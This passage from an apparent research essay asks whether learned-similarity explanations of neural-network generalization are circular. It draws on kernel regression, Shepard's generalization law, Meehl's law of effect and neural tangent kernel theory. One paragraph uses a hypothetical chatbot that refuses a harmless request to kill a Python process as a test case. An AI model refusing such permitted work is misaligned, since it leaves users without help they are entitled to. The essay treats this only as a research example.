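where c = nλ. The first term is the average squared error on the training data. The second is a penalty for complicated functions, where k determines what counts as complicated. In the example with A and B, c = 1 means λ = 0.5. Fitting both answers exactly then costs 1 in penalty, whereas going halfway costs 0.25 in error and 0.25 in penalty, so halfway is better.

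Without the penalty, a learner can fit its data by giving very similar inputs very different predictions. Suppose two training inputs have a similarity of 0.98 but opposite answers, +1 and −1. To fit both exactly, kernel regression needs weights of 50 and −50. A new input that is slightly more similar to the first than to the second, say 0.90 against 0.88, then gets a prediction of 50 × 0.02 = 1, the same as the first input's answer. With c = 1, the weights are about 0.98 and −0.98, and the prediction is about 0.02. Both learners use the same kernel, but only the one with the penalty gives such similar inputs similar predictions.

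Neural networks can have something like c without anyone choosing it. If we trained the weights in the A and B example gradually from zero and stopped when half the error was left, the predictions would again be 0.380 and −0.293. Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational biases from procedural ones. Stopping early is a procedural bias, and measuring cosines between activations doesn't reveal it.

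A defender of similarity could reply that c is part of the similarity measure. Kanagawa and colleagues show that we can add the noise variance to the kernel itself, as extra similarity between each input and itself, and then fit the training data exactly without changing the predictions for inputs outside it. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help anyone trying to measure similarity in a network. The cosine between a representation and itself is always 1, so the extra amount has to come from somewhere else.

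For kernel regression, then, the learned-similarity account restates only part of the inductive bias.

### Writing the kernel down and reading it off

None of this makes kernel regression circular. Anyone who writes down k and c before seeing the answers to C and D has made a prediction, and network 2 would refute it. Calling k a bias instead of a similarity measure doesn't weaken the prediction.

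The trouble starts when someone works k out from f. Let g(x) be the answer, +1 or −1, that a trained network actually gives to x, and define the similarity of two inputs as g(x) g(x′). This is the output measure from the previous section, and it is a perfectly valid kernel. If the network has learned all n of its training answers, kernel regression with this kernel and any c above zero predicts

f(x) = g(x) · n / (n + c).

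With two training items and c = 1, network 1 gets predictions of 2/3 for C and −2/3 for D, and network 2 gets −2/3 and 2/3. Both sets have the right signs.

In the Gaussian process reading, this kernel corresponds to the prior belief that the true function is some multiple of g. A researcher who held that belief before training would be making a bold prediction about C and D, but one who adopted it after seeing the network's answers to both would be predicting nothing. The kernel and the formula are the same in both cases, so the circularity comes from where the researcher got the kernel.

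Even a kernel taken from a network's behaviour is circular only as an explanation of that same behaviour. If we retrain the network with the answers to A and B swapped, the same kernel predicts that the answers to C and D will also swap, which could easily be false.

In an intermediate case, which is common in practice, the researcher uses the training answers to choose the kernel. Many kernels have an adjustable length-scale, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For one popular kernel, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61 if the length-scale is 1, 0.004 if it is 0.3, and 0.95 if it is 3. *Regression*, a chapter in Rasmussen and Williams's book, fits all three to the same data. With the shortest length-scale, almost all the variation in the data looks like real changes in the function and the estimated noise is close to zero, whereas with the longest,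 much of the variation looks like noise.

The chapter compares the three priors by their marginal likelihood, the probability that each assigns to the training answers. This is clearly highest for the length-scale of 1, the one that generated the data. The calculation uses the training inputs and answers but not the learner's predictions for new inputs, so those predictions can still fail even though the data have shaped the kernel. A similarity measure can therefore be learned without being circular, which matters for neural networks because they learn theirs.

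Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish "data-only" learners, which take only data as input, from "model-dependent" ones, which also require someone to supply a bias explicitly. Kernel regression is model-dependent, so it has an advantage over a neural network in that a researcher can look up its similarity measure. No one specifies a trained network's similarity measure, so a researcher has to find it by some means other than the answers it is supposed to predict.

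## How psychologists answered the same charge

Nobody can look up an animal's similarity measure either, so psychologists have had to find other ways to measure it. Pavlov found that a dog trained to salivate at one sound also salivated at others, and salivated more the closer they were in pitch to the original. Psychologists call the resulting curve a generalization gradient. The obvious explanation is that a new sound's similarity to the original determines how strongly the dog responds, but testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the salivation.

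Physical differences are a poor measure of similarity, as the psychologist Roger Shepard argued in a 1987 paper that Hong (2023) summarizes in *Universal law of generalization (1)*. Generalization gradients plotted against physical differences vary in shape across species and kinds of stimulus, and some go back up, as can happen when a tone is a full octave from the original. Other psychologists tried adding up just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can detect, but this was hard to do with animals. In 1951 Bush and Mosteller wrote that they saw "no alternative to using the amount of generalization as an operational definition" of similarity.

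That definition invites the charge of circularity. Shepard also measured similarity by generalization, but he used those measurements to find a law that could have been false.

### A map made from mistakes

In a typical experiment, people learn a different name for each of n stimuli, such as n colours, and sometimes mix them up. Let pᵢⱼ be how often they give stimulus i the name of stimulus j. Shepard's measure of generalization between the two is

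gᵢⱼ = √(pᵢⱼ pⱼᵢ / (pᵢᵢ pⱼⱼ)).

Suppose that someone shown colour 1 calls it by its own name 80 per cent of the time and by colour 2's name 10 per cent of the time. When shown colour 2, they use its own name 50 per cent of the time and colour 1's name 40 per cent of the time. Then g = √(0.1 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.32.

The next step is multidimensional scaling, which turns these numbers into a map. Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) describes a computer program that does this by assuming only that generalization always falls as distance rises. The program gives each stimulus a point and moves the points until, as nearly as possible, the most confusable pair is closest together, the next most confusable pair is next closest, and so on. Shepard took the resulting map as a model of the subject's "psychological space".

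He then plotted generalization against distance on the map. The gradients that had looked so different when plotted against physical measurements now had nearly the same shape, a steep fall that gradually levels off, close to

g = e⁻ᵈ,

where d is the distance in suitable units. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, list some of the data that fit this curve, including people's confusions between speech sounds and between circles of different sizes, and confusions between colours in both people and pigeons. Shepard called it a universal law of generalization.

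### What could have failed

The map is built from the same confusions that the curve describes, so whether the fit was guaranteed depends on how many dimensions the map has. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but a map in d dimensions has only nd coordinates. Twenty stimuli, for example, make 190 pairs but have only 40 coordinates on a flat map. Three of those only set the position and rotation of the whole map, which leaves 37 numbers to account for 190 pairs.

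Plenty of data would not fit a flat map. If all twenty stimuli were equally easy to confuse with one another, no flat map could show it, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. Twenty such points need 19 dimensions, but a map with 19 dimensions can fit any data. We can start with all the points equally far apart and then slightly change each of the 190 distances, without affecting the others, to get whatever order we like. The curve can then have any falling shape too. Shepard's argument therefore depends on finding a map with few dimensions. Using a network's output as its representation guarantees a fit in the same way that using 19 dimensions does.

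Hong explains that when there are many points and few dimensions, the order of the distances nearly fixes the distances themselves. The program requires generalization to fall with distance, but it doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The curve could have been a straight line, or it could have had different shapes for colours and speech sounds.

Suppose three tones lie in a line on a listener's map, with B between A and C, and that generalization is 0.5 between A and B and 0.4 between B and C. Distances along a line add up, so under Shepard's law the generalizations multiply, and generalization between A and C should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A Gaussian curve, exp(−d²), would give 0.04, and a linear decline would give zero. The listener's confusions between A and C can therefore refute the law, even though we inferred the other two distances from the same listener's confusions. This answers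 the circularity charge by denying premise 5, because the behaviour used as evidence differs from the behaviour predicted.

### A reason to expect the curve

Shepard also derived the shape of the curve without using any confusion data. His main assumption was that a stimulus with an important consequence belongs to a region of stimuli that share that consequence, and that the individual doesn't know the region's location, size or shape (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990, *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*).

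Suppose a bird eats a caterpillar that makes it sick, then finds one that is slightly longer. Caterpillars of the harmful kind cover some range of lengths, which includes the first caterpillar. If the range has size s and every position for it is equally likely, the chance that it also includes a caterpillar at distance d is (s − d)/s, or zero if d is larger than s. For a range of 4 millimetres and a difference of 1 millimetre, the chance is 3/4. The bird doesn't know s, so we average over the possible sizes, where p(s) says how probable each size is:

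g(d) = ∫ p(s) (s − d)/s ds, for s from d to infinity.

Differentiating twice gives g″(d) = p(d)/d. Probabilities can't be negative, so the curve never bends downwards, whatever sizes the bird expects. For the distribution p(s) = (2/μ)² s e^(−2s/μ), which has average size μ, the curve is exactly exponential, g(d) = e^(−2d/μ). Other distributions give similar curves.

The derivation explains why animals might generalize in this way, but it does not determine where any stimulus lies on the map. Chater and Vitányi also object that it concerns inferences from past cases to new ones, whereas much of Shepard's evidence consists of confusions, which might just be failures to tell two stimuli apart. They report that a Gaussian fits many sets of confusion data better than an exponential does, and suggest that this happens when the stimuli are hard to distinguish. People also misremember complex things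 as simple ones more often than the reverse. For example, they may remember mauve as bright red. The formula for g hides this asymmetry because it combines confusions in both directions.

A better test would establish the distances before collecting the generalization data, and Cheng's *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000) comes closer to this. Cheng tested how honeybees generalize over their distance from a landmark and their direction to it, and derived the scales for both from theory. The results followed Shepard's law on both dimensions. This test is more independent than one that uses a map made from the bees' own responses, though it covers only two very simple dimensions.

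### Using the map for another task

A map made from one task can also predict behaviour in another. In the early 1960s, Shepard and his colleagues asked whether people's mistakes in naming stimuli would predict their mistakes in sorting them into categories. The idea, later called the mapping hypothesis, is that people learn categories the same way they learn names, except that several stimuli share a label. Confusing two stimuli therefore causes a sorting error only if they belong to different categories, so researchers can calculate the sorting errors in advance from the naming data.

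The prediction was risky, and it partly failed. It worked fairly well for stimuli whose dimensions people find hard to separate, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour. It did badly when people could easily attend to the dimensions separately, as with the size of a circle and the angle of a line drawn inside it. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people had the same representation in both tasks but attended to different dimensions of it.

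Robert Nosofsky built this suggestion into his generalized context model in 1986. The model stretches or shrinks each dimension of the map by an attention weight, calculates the similarity e⁻ᵈ between the new stimulus and every remembered example, and predicts

P(category 1) = (total similarity to category 1) / (total similarity to all categories).

In Nosofsky's experiments this predicted people's sorting better than the simple mapping hypothesis did, but the weights reintroduce some of the freedom that the map had removed. Suppose a new circle differs from the only example of category 1 by 2 units of size, and from the only example of category 2 by 1 unit of angle. With both weights at 1, the similarities are e⁻² = 0.135 for category 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.368 for category 2, so the probability of category 1 is 0.27. If people attend mostly to angle, with weights of 1.75 for angle and 0.25 for size,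 the similarities become 0.607 for category 1 and 0.174 for category 2, and the probability of category 1 rises to 0.78.

As with Tversky's formula, a researcher who could choose new weights for each circle could explain any answer. But the model uses one weight per dimension for the whole task. With twenty circles and two dimensions, two weights have to fit twenty answers, so the model could get many of them wrong. Estimating the weights from some of the circles and predicting the answers for the others would be an even better test.

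As in kernel regression, the similarities alone don't determine every prediction. ALCOVE, a neural-network version of Nosofsky's model that John Kruschke published in 1992, can use the same distances and similarities, but its predictions depend on the difference between the two total similarities, while those of Nosofsky's model depend on their ratio. For a stimulus that is far from every example, the totals might be 0.02 and 0.002. Both models then make category 1 more likely, but Nosofsky's gives it a probability of 0.91, and ALCOVE, with all its weights set to 1, gives it 0.504.

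### Asking people twice

Another way to avoid circularity is to measure similarity and generalization separately and compare them. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, did this with photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 120 of each, which make 7,140 pairs per set. For similarity, they took 214,200 ratings that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths had already collected by asking people how alike two pictures were. For generalization, they collected 390,819 ratings by asking 2,406 people in the United States questions such as how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. They made up the enzyme so that nobody could answer from knowledge of biology.

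They made a separate four-dimensional map from each set of ratings and fitted an exponential curve to each. The second and third columns below show the share of the variation in the ratings that the curve explained, and the last column shows how strongly the two kinds of rating correlated.

| Pictures | Fit to similarity ratings | Fit to generalization ratings | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
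| Animals | 0.854 | 0.522 | 0.71 |
| Fruits | 0.575 | 0.320 | 0.55 |
| Vegetables | 0.645 | 0.202 | 0.36 |

Marjieh and colleagues conclude that Shepard's law holds for natural images. An exponential curve fit better than a straight line in all six cases, and a much more flexible curve did not fit meaningfully better than the exponential. For the generalization ratings, though, the exponential's advantage over a straight line was only about 0.02 each time, so those ratings provide little evidence about the curve's exact shape.

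The correlations in the last column address the circularity charge directly, because the similarity and generalization ratings came from different people answering different questions. The six fits don't, because each curve describes the same ratings that produced its map. The similarity ratings predict the generalization ratings fairly well for animals but poorly for vegetables, and much of the reason for the poor prediction is noise. When Marjieh and colleagues split the vegetable generalization ratings into random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19. The standard correction for such noise would raise the three correlations to roughly 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72. So similarity and generalization are closely related, but they aren't the same thing under two names.

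People can say how alike two pictures look, and there is good reason to think their answers reflect how they reason about the pictures. This gives the study an advantage that researchers studying networks may lack. A language model can also rate similarity, but its rating may not reflect the representation that governs its behaviour.

### Meehl and the sunflower seeds

Psychologists had an even older argument about whether explaining behavior by rewards is circular. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that leads to a satisfying result. Critics asked how anyone could tell that a result was satisfying except by seeing the animal repeat the response. If there is no other way to tell, then, as the psychologist Leo Postman put the criticism, the law means only that the animal does what it does because it does it.

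Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, distinguishes two meanings of "circular". A definition is circular if it uses the word it defines, directly or through other definitions, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Critics disliked the definition of a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the responses it immediately follows. That definition isn't circular, because its terms are "stimulus", "response" and "strength", and an observer can tell that a rat turns right more often than before without knowing anything about reinforcement. Nor does anybody prove the law of effect from the definition. Psychologists on both sides were still running experiments to test the law, which would be pointless if it were true by definition.

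Meehl admits that this leaves an uneasy feeling. Something always happens after a response, if only the feeling of the animal's own movement, so whenever an animal learns, a defender of the law could call one of these events the reinforcer. Meehl considers whether psychologists could avoid this by defining reinforcers by pleasure, physical properties, or events in the nervous system, without mentioning learning. Defining them by pleasure doesn't help with rats. Nobody knew of a physical property that all rewards shared, and anyone looking for one would first need a list of rewards. Even the physiology of hunger was poorly understood, let alone that of a rat's preference for having the light off.

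He therefore goes back to behaviour and imagines a Martian scientist who knows nothing about food or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. Unlike a left turn, a right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right and takes the rat into a knotty wooden box, next to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these results one at a time and finds that only the seeds make a difference, and only if the rat hasn't just eaten.

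So far the Martian knows only that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. Even this narrow claim could have been false, and it predicts what other hungry rats will do in the maze. The Martian then tests other responses and finds that the seeds also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. Meehl calls a reinforcer trans-situational if it strengthens every response the animal can learn, and he states two laws.

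The Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. To refute it, someone would have to find a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. Meehl defines "learnable" without mentioning reinforcers, so a defender of the law can't dismiss every failure by calling the response unlearnable. He allows exceptions when a stronger response interferes. For example, it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because the cat would eat the liver.

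The Strong Law of Effect adds that animals learn only through trans-situational reinforcers. One could refute it by showing that an animal learned something when no such reinforcer was present, or that it would have learned the same thing without the reinforcer. Meehl thought this law was much more doubtful. He also conceded that it would be hard to design an experiment to refute the law as long as it did not specify amounts and times.

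Meehl considers a rat that learns to turn right although nobody can find any reward outside the rat. Someone might suggest that turning right is its own reward. Meehl thinks even this suggestion, which sounds like a bad excuse, could be tested. An experimenter could in principle block the sensations that come from turning right and see whether learning stops, or produce them artificially and see whether they strengthen some other response, such as lifting a paw.

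If force is defined as whatever accelerates a mass, the definition alone doesn't imply that a wire carrying a current will deflect a compass needle. Physicists had to discover that. Similarly, Meehl says it would be nice to know exactly which stimuli will reward a species before studying it, but it is irrational to demand this of a definition. Once psychologists have learned from experience that all non-toxic substances containing sugar reward animals from rats to humans, they can predict the effect of a sweet substance that nobody has tried.

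The same reasoning applies to similarity in a network. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request to kill a Python process, and a researcher infers that it represents the request as similar to requests about poisoning people. The researcher could fine-tune the chatbot to refuse poisoning requests in French, leaving the Python request out of the new training data, and check whether it now refuses the Python request in French too. If it still refuses in English, the similarity inferred from the refusals has failed to predict anything new. If it refuses in French, the cause might be something else, such as a tendency to give all its refusals in French, so the researcher would also have to test harmful requests that the chatbot seems to represent as less similar to the poisoning requests.

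A 1978 defence of the law of effect agrees that the law isn't circular in either of Meehl's senses, but argues that whether it holds across situations isn't crucial to the question, because this is only one of many grounds for appealing to a general law. This seems correct, and Meehl's own argument supports it, since he deals with both kinds of circularity before he introduces the Martian. From the first finding about the maze, we can already predict what the next rat will do. Showing that the seeds work elsewhere makes the law far more useful, but the law wouldn't be empty without it.

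### Overlap inside a network

In the 1990s the argument moved to neural networks as models of how people learn. Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, played babies three-word sentences that followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then played both patterns using only new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the sixteen babies preferred the sentences with the unfamiliar pattern, so they had evidently noticed the pattern and not just the words. Marcus and his colleagues couldn't get a neural network to do the same, because training never adjusted the weights attached to words the network hadn't seen. They concluded that babies learn abstract rules, like those of algebra.

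James McClelland and David Plaut replied that a network generalizes to a new input when its representation of that input overlaps with its representations of the training inputs. This overlap can arise in internal representations that the network learns, even if the raw inputs don't overlap. They suggested several ways the overlap might arise. For example, the words might differ in loudness, so that old and new sentences shared a pattern like loud–soft–soft, or a baby's hearing might already register whether a sound repeats the one before it.

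Marcus agreed that these networks depend on overlap, and took this as a reason to doubt that they could explain how people handle entirely new items. McClelland and Plaut's reply is vulnerable to the circularity charge because it could easily be made to fit any result, with overlap in the internal representations inferred from whether the network generalized. Their suggestion about loudness avoids this problem because someone could check the recordings.

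Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin tried to look at the representations directly. They gave the baby sentences to a network already trained to divide speech into words, recorded its internal activations, and found that a boundary could separate the sentences with the familiar pattern from the others. Marcus replied, in the same set of letters as Seidenberg and Elman's *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999), that some boundary was almost certain to separate them because there were only four different test sentences and 80 hidden units. As with the 19-dimensional map, there were so few points and so many dimensions that any division of the sentences into two groups would probably have worked.

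As a check, Christiansen and Curtin moved some sentences into the wrong group and found that the separation failed. But they had repeated each sentence several times, so the check put copies of the same sentence in both groups, and no boundary could have separated those copies. Marcus suggested testing instead whether a boundary could separate sentences beginning with "ba" from those beginning with "ko". More importantly, he wanted evidence that the internal representations caused the network's behaviour. Activations can contain a distinction that the network never uses, like the lower-case number in the Python example.

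All sides in this exchange assumed that generalization requires some kind of overlap. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) tested this assumption with two very small tasks. In one, networks learned to copy five-digit binary numbers. They were trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, and tested only on odd numbers, which end in 1. An ordinary network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly, while a convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position, copied all of them.

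The other task used the babies' sentences, with a separate input for each word so that old and new sentences shared no active inputs. The ordinary network sorted 45 per cent of the new sentences correctly, which is about chance, and the convolutional network sorted them all correctly. The convolutional network applied the same weights to each word's pattern of appearances, so it responded in the same way to "ga" in "ga ti ga" and "wo" in "wo fe wo", which both appear in the first and third places.

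The copying task is a serious problem for the simple learned-similarity recipe. The training input most similar to 00011 is 00010, with a cosine of 0.71, so the recipe predicts 00010, but the convolutional network outputs 00011. Choosing a different similarity measure for whole inputs can't fix this, because the recipe only returns answers from the training data, and all of those end in 0. Kernel regression that predicts each digit separately also fails, since a weighted sum of zeros is zero. Premise 2 of the circularity charge therefore needs the condition used in its proof, that the network answers new inputs with responses it has already learned.

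A defender of similarity could compare single digits instead of whole numbers. The training data contain many 1s that the network has to copy, though never in the last position. If a 1 in the last position counts as similar to a 1 anywhere else, the recipe predicts the right answer. Mitchell and Bowers prefer to call this a symmetry: moving a digit to another position moves the output in the same way. Under either description, the relevant similarity follows from the weight sharing, which the designer chose before training, so nobody has to infer it from how the network treats odd numbers.

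## Calculating similarity before any training

Sharing weights across positions makes some inputs alike before a network has seen any data. For one class of networks, the design fixes a similarity for every pair of inputs, and kernel regression with that similarity gives the outputs the network will have after training. Premise 3 of the circularity charge, that the similarity measure doesn't exist until training is over, is therefore false for these networks. Most networks in use fall outside this class, but a more recent calculation covers some networks whose representations change during training.

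### Gradients as representations

When training corrects a network's answer to one input, it changes the answers to other inputs too. The size of the change depends on the gradient of the output, ∇f(x), which is a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the answer to x rises as that weight increases. If a training example x′ has the desired answer y′, a small training step of size η on that example changes the answer to x by about

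η (y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The dot product at the end is the neural tangent kernel,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

A simple example is a network with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the input x, so k is the dot product of the two inputs. For A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.9, 0.2), k(A, C) is 0.9 and k(A, B) is 0. A gradient step on A that raises the answer to A by 0.1 therefore raises the answer to C by 0.09 and doesn't change the answer to B.

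For a single step, a critic could rightly object that k is just generalization renamed, because it measures how far a correction to one answer carries over to another. But we can calculate k from the initial weights, before taking any steps. The further claim that this initial k predicts the result of thousands of steps can be false, because in most networks the gradients change as the weights do.

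### Lazy networks and feature learning

A third weight is enough to make the kernel change. Let f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), so that v₁ and v₂ turn the input into one hidden number and u multiplies it. The kernel is now

k(x, x′) = (v · x)(v · x′) + u² (x · x′).

Suppose we start from u = 1 and v = (0, 0), where k(A, B) = 0, and train the network to output +1 for A and −1 for B. With very small steps, training ends at u = 1.41 and v = (0.71, −0.71). The network now treats A and B as opposites, with k(A, B) = −0.5 and a cosine of −0.2 between the two gradients.

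If training starts from u = 10 instead, v only has to reach (0.1, −0.1) for the network to give the same answers. The cosine between the gradients ends at −0.0001, so the kernel has hardly changed. Both networks learn the same function here because two training answers are enough to determine a function this simple. In larger networks, the two kinds of training usually lead to different functions.

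Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around its initial weights. They show that almost any model trains this way if its initial output is close to zero and we multiply its output by a large enough number. The alternative is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially.

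Making a network very wide can also make it lazy. Its output is then a sum over so many hidden units that each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and the gradients barely change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network get wider, its kernel approaches a fixed limit and stays there during training. The limit depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity (the function each unit applies to its input) and the variance of its random initial weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the linear approximation also matched networks of practical size very well.

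Width has this effect only under some scalings of the weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a second infinite-width limit, the mean-field regime, in which the representations do change.

We can use the lazy limit to make a prediction about C and D. Suppose A, B, C and D are the raw inputs, all scaled to length 1, and the network has one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Without the constant terms that networks often add to each unit, Jacot and colleagues' formula for the limiting kernel becomes

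k = (2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) / 2π,

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. C is at 12.5 degrees to A and 77.5 degrees to B, so its similarities are 0.943 and 0.279. A and B are at right angles and have a similarity of 0.159. Kernel regression with c = 0 then gives f(C) = 0.79, and the same calculation for D = (0.3, 0.8) gives f(D) = −0.62. These are network 1's signs, and we haven't trained a network or looked at its answers.

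### What a network learns from n examples

We can also use the initial kernel to predict which patterns a lazy network will learn easily and which it will hardly learn. Suppose a pattern assigns an answer to every possible input, and we replace each answer with an average of all the answers, weighted by similarity. For certain patterns, called the kernel's eigenfunctions, this averaging only multiplies the whole pattern by a number, called its eigenvalue. If the inputs lie on a circle and similarity fades with distance, the eigenfunctions are waves around the circle. Slow waves have large eigenvalues, while rapid waves have small ones because their peaks and troughs are close together and nearly cancel when averaged.

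Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, estimate how well kernel regression learns each eigenfunction with the formula

learnability = eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + q).

A learnability of 0.9 means that when the true answers follow this pattern, the learned function contains 90 per cent of it on average. The number q is the same for every eigenfunction, so if q = 1, eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 0.1 give learnabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.09.

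We don't choose q to fit the results. It follows from the number of training examples n, the constant c from kernel regression and the eigenvalues, because it has to satisfy

n = (sum of all the learnabilities) + c/q.

If the three eigenvalues above are the only ones, q = 1 corresponds to two training examples and c = 0.51. With eight examples and the same c, q falls to about 0.09 and the learnabilities rise to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.52.

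When c = 0, the learnabilities add up to exactly n, which is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorems. Increasing one eigenvalue can only help the network learn that pattern and hurt its learning of the others. Simon and colleagues use the rule to predict a failure when the inputs are strings of 21 binary digits and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Changing any single digit reverses the answer. Always answering 0 gives an average squared error of 1. For any kernel that depends only on the inputs' lengths and dot product, getting that error below 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

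Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on networks with four hidden layers of 500 units each. The tasks included artificial problems and two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The predicted learnability and test error closely matched those of the trained networks, averaged over 15 runs for each image task. In a separate test on an artificial problem, the predictions remained informative for networks only 50 units wide.

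For the image tasks, Simon and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues and the makeup of the true answers from about 10,000 labelled images. The predictions used more labels than a small training set contains, but not the trained networks' answers. The researchers also subtracted each network's random initial output, because kernel regression doesn't predict it. They found that high learning rates tended to worsen the match between the predictions and the networks.

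*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates the eigenvalues without comparing every pair of images. The method uses the covariance of the raw pixels, which describes how much the images vary in each direction, and a breakdown of the true answers into polynomials. These were enough to predict kernel regression's test error at different training-set sizes on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. The approximation was less accurate for simpler data, such as MNIST and tables of numbers, because their distributions are further from a Gaussian.

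Learnability describes average performance over many possible training sets, so it can't identify which harmless request a chatbot will refuse. It could still help predict, for example, whether a network will learn to get the coin or to go right. Simon and colleagues suggest using their theory to construct problems in which a kernel method might learn an undesirable but "simpler" function instead of the desired one.

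### Networks that outgrow their first kernel

The networks that perform best on images are usually not lazy. Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and linearized versions of two widened image networks on CIFAR-10. The ordinary VGG-11 network classified 89.7 per cent of the test images correctly and the linearized one 61.7 per cent. For a ResNet, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. These gaps probably overstate the value of feature learning, because the linearized networks also failed to fit their training data. Two older methods that used fixed, unlearned features reached 82 and 84 per cent.

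Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, made a fairer comparison by measuring how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. Their network distinguished dogs from horses, and its error fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.307, where n is the number of training examples. The exponent was −0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and −0.185 for the network's own initial kernel. At these rates, ten times as much data would halve the network's error but reduce the infinite-width kernel's error by only 39 per cent.

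The network's kernel kept improving through most of training. When Vyas and colleagues made the network much wider, its performance eventually got worse and approached that of the infinite-width kernel. The theorem about infinite width is correct, but the networks that generalize best are far from that limit.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They drew artificial answers from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. They then trained networks 10,000 units wide on two-thirds of the data and predicted the rest. The typical error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, compared with 0.063 for kernel regression with either matching kernel. Kernel regression had an advantage because its kernel had generated the data, but networks equivalent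 to it should have shared that advantage. The gap could come from the finite width, the step size, stopping training too early or the random initial outputs, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Whether the kernel stays constant also depends on the error measure. *Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that it does when training minimizes squared error. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct answers. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its cross-entropy by making its outputs more extreme, so its weights can keep growing. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows the kernel of a network 2,000 units wide moving steadily further from its initial values during training with cross-entropy.

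The initial kernel predicts poorly partly because it still compares raw inputs. Karkada and colleagues note that for a wide, fully connected network, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product. For photographs, this amounts to comparing pixels, and scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would not change the kernel. Convolutional networks have better initial kernels, but people train networks largely because training improves on the initial similarities.

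The initial kernel can still be informative about networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks of this kind to calculate various polynomials of CIFAR-5m images. The time needed to learn a polynomial was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its predicted eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long. The initial similarity predicted the order of learning even though it changed during training.

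### A kernel for the whole training path

If the kernel changes during training, we could add up its values along the way. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, does this with the path kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt,

where the integral runs over the whole of training and the gradients use the weights at each time t. Each tiny step changes the answer to x by a sum over the training examples, in which each example contributes its current error signal times its current similarity to x. Adding up all the steps gives

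f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where b is the network's answer to x before training and aᵢ is the average error signal from example i. The result is exact when the steps are infinitely small, whatever the network's architecture.

This looks like kernel regression, but the coefficients depend on the new input x. Each aᵢ is an average over training, weighted by the similarity between example i and x at each moment. Domingos also gives a version that moves all the error signals into the similarity measure, so that every coefficient is −1.

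The path kernel comes closest to fitting the circularity charge. If gradient descent had produced network 2 instead of network 1, the theorem would have been equally true of network 2, with the path kernel from its own training run. So we can't predict a network's answers to C and D from knowing only that it is a path-kernel machine. The charge doesn't fit perfectly, because the kernel isn't inferred from those answers. But the formula requires the complete training run, and its sum equals the answer the finished network would give. The formula is more useful for tracing an answer back to individual training examples, which is the aim of gradient-based data attribution.

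Domingos argues that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep learning discovers new representations, because deep learning relies on the gradients of a function chosen in advance. This seems too strong, because the designer chooses the form of the function, but the gradients also depend on weights that the network learns. In the three-weight network that started from u = 1, the gradients for A and B began at right angles and ended up pointing partly in opposite directions.

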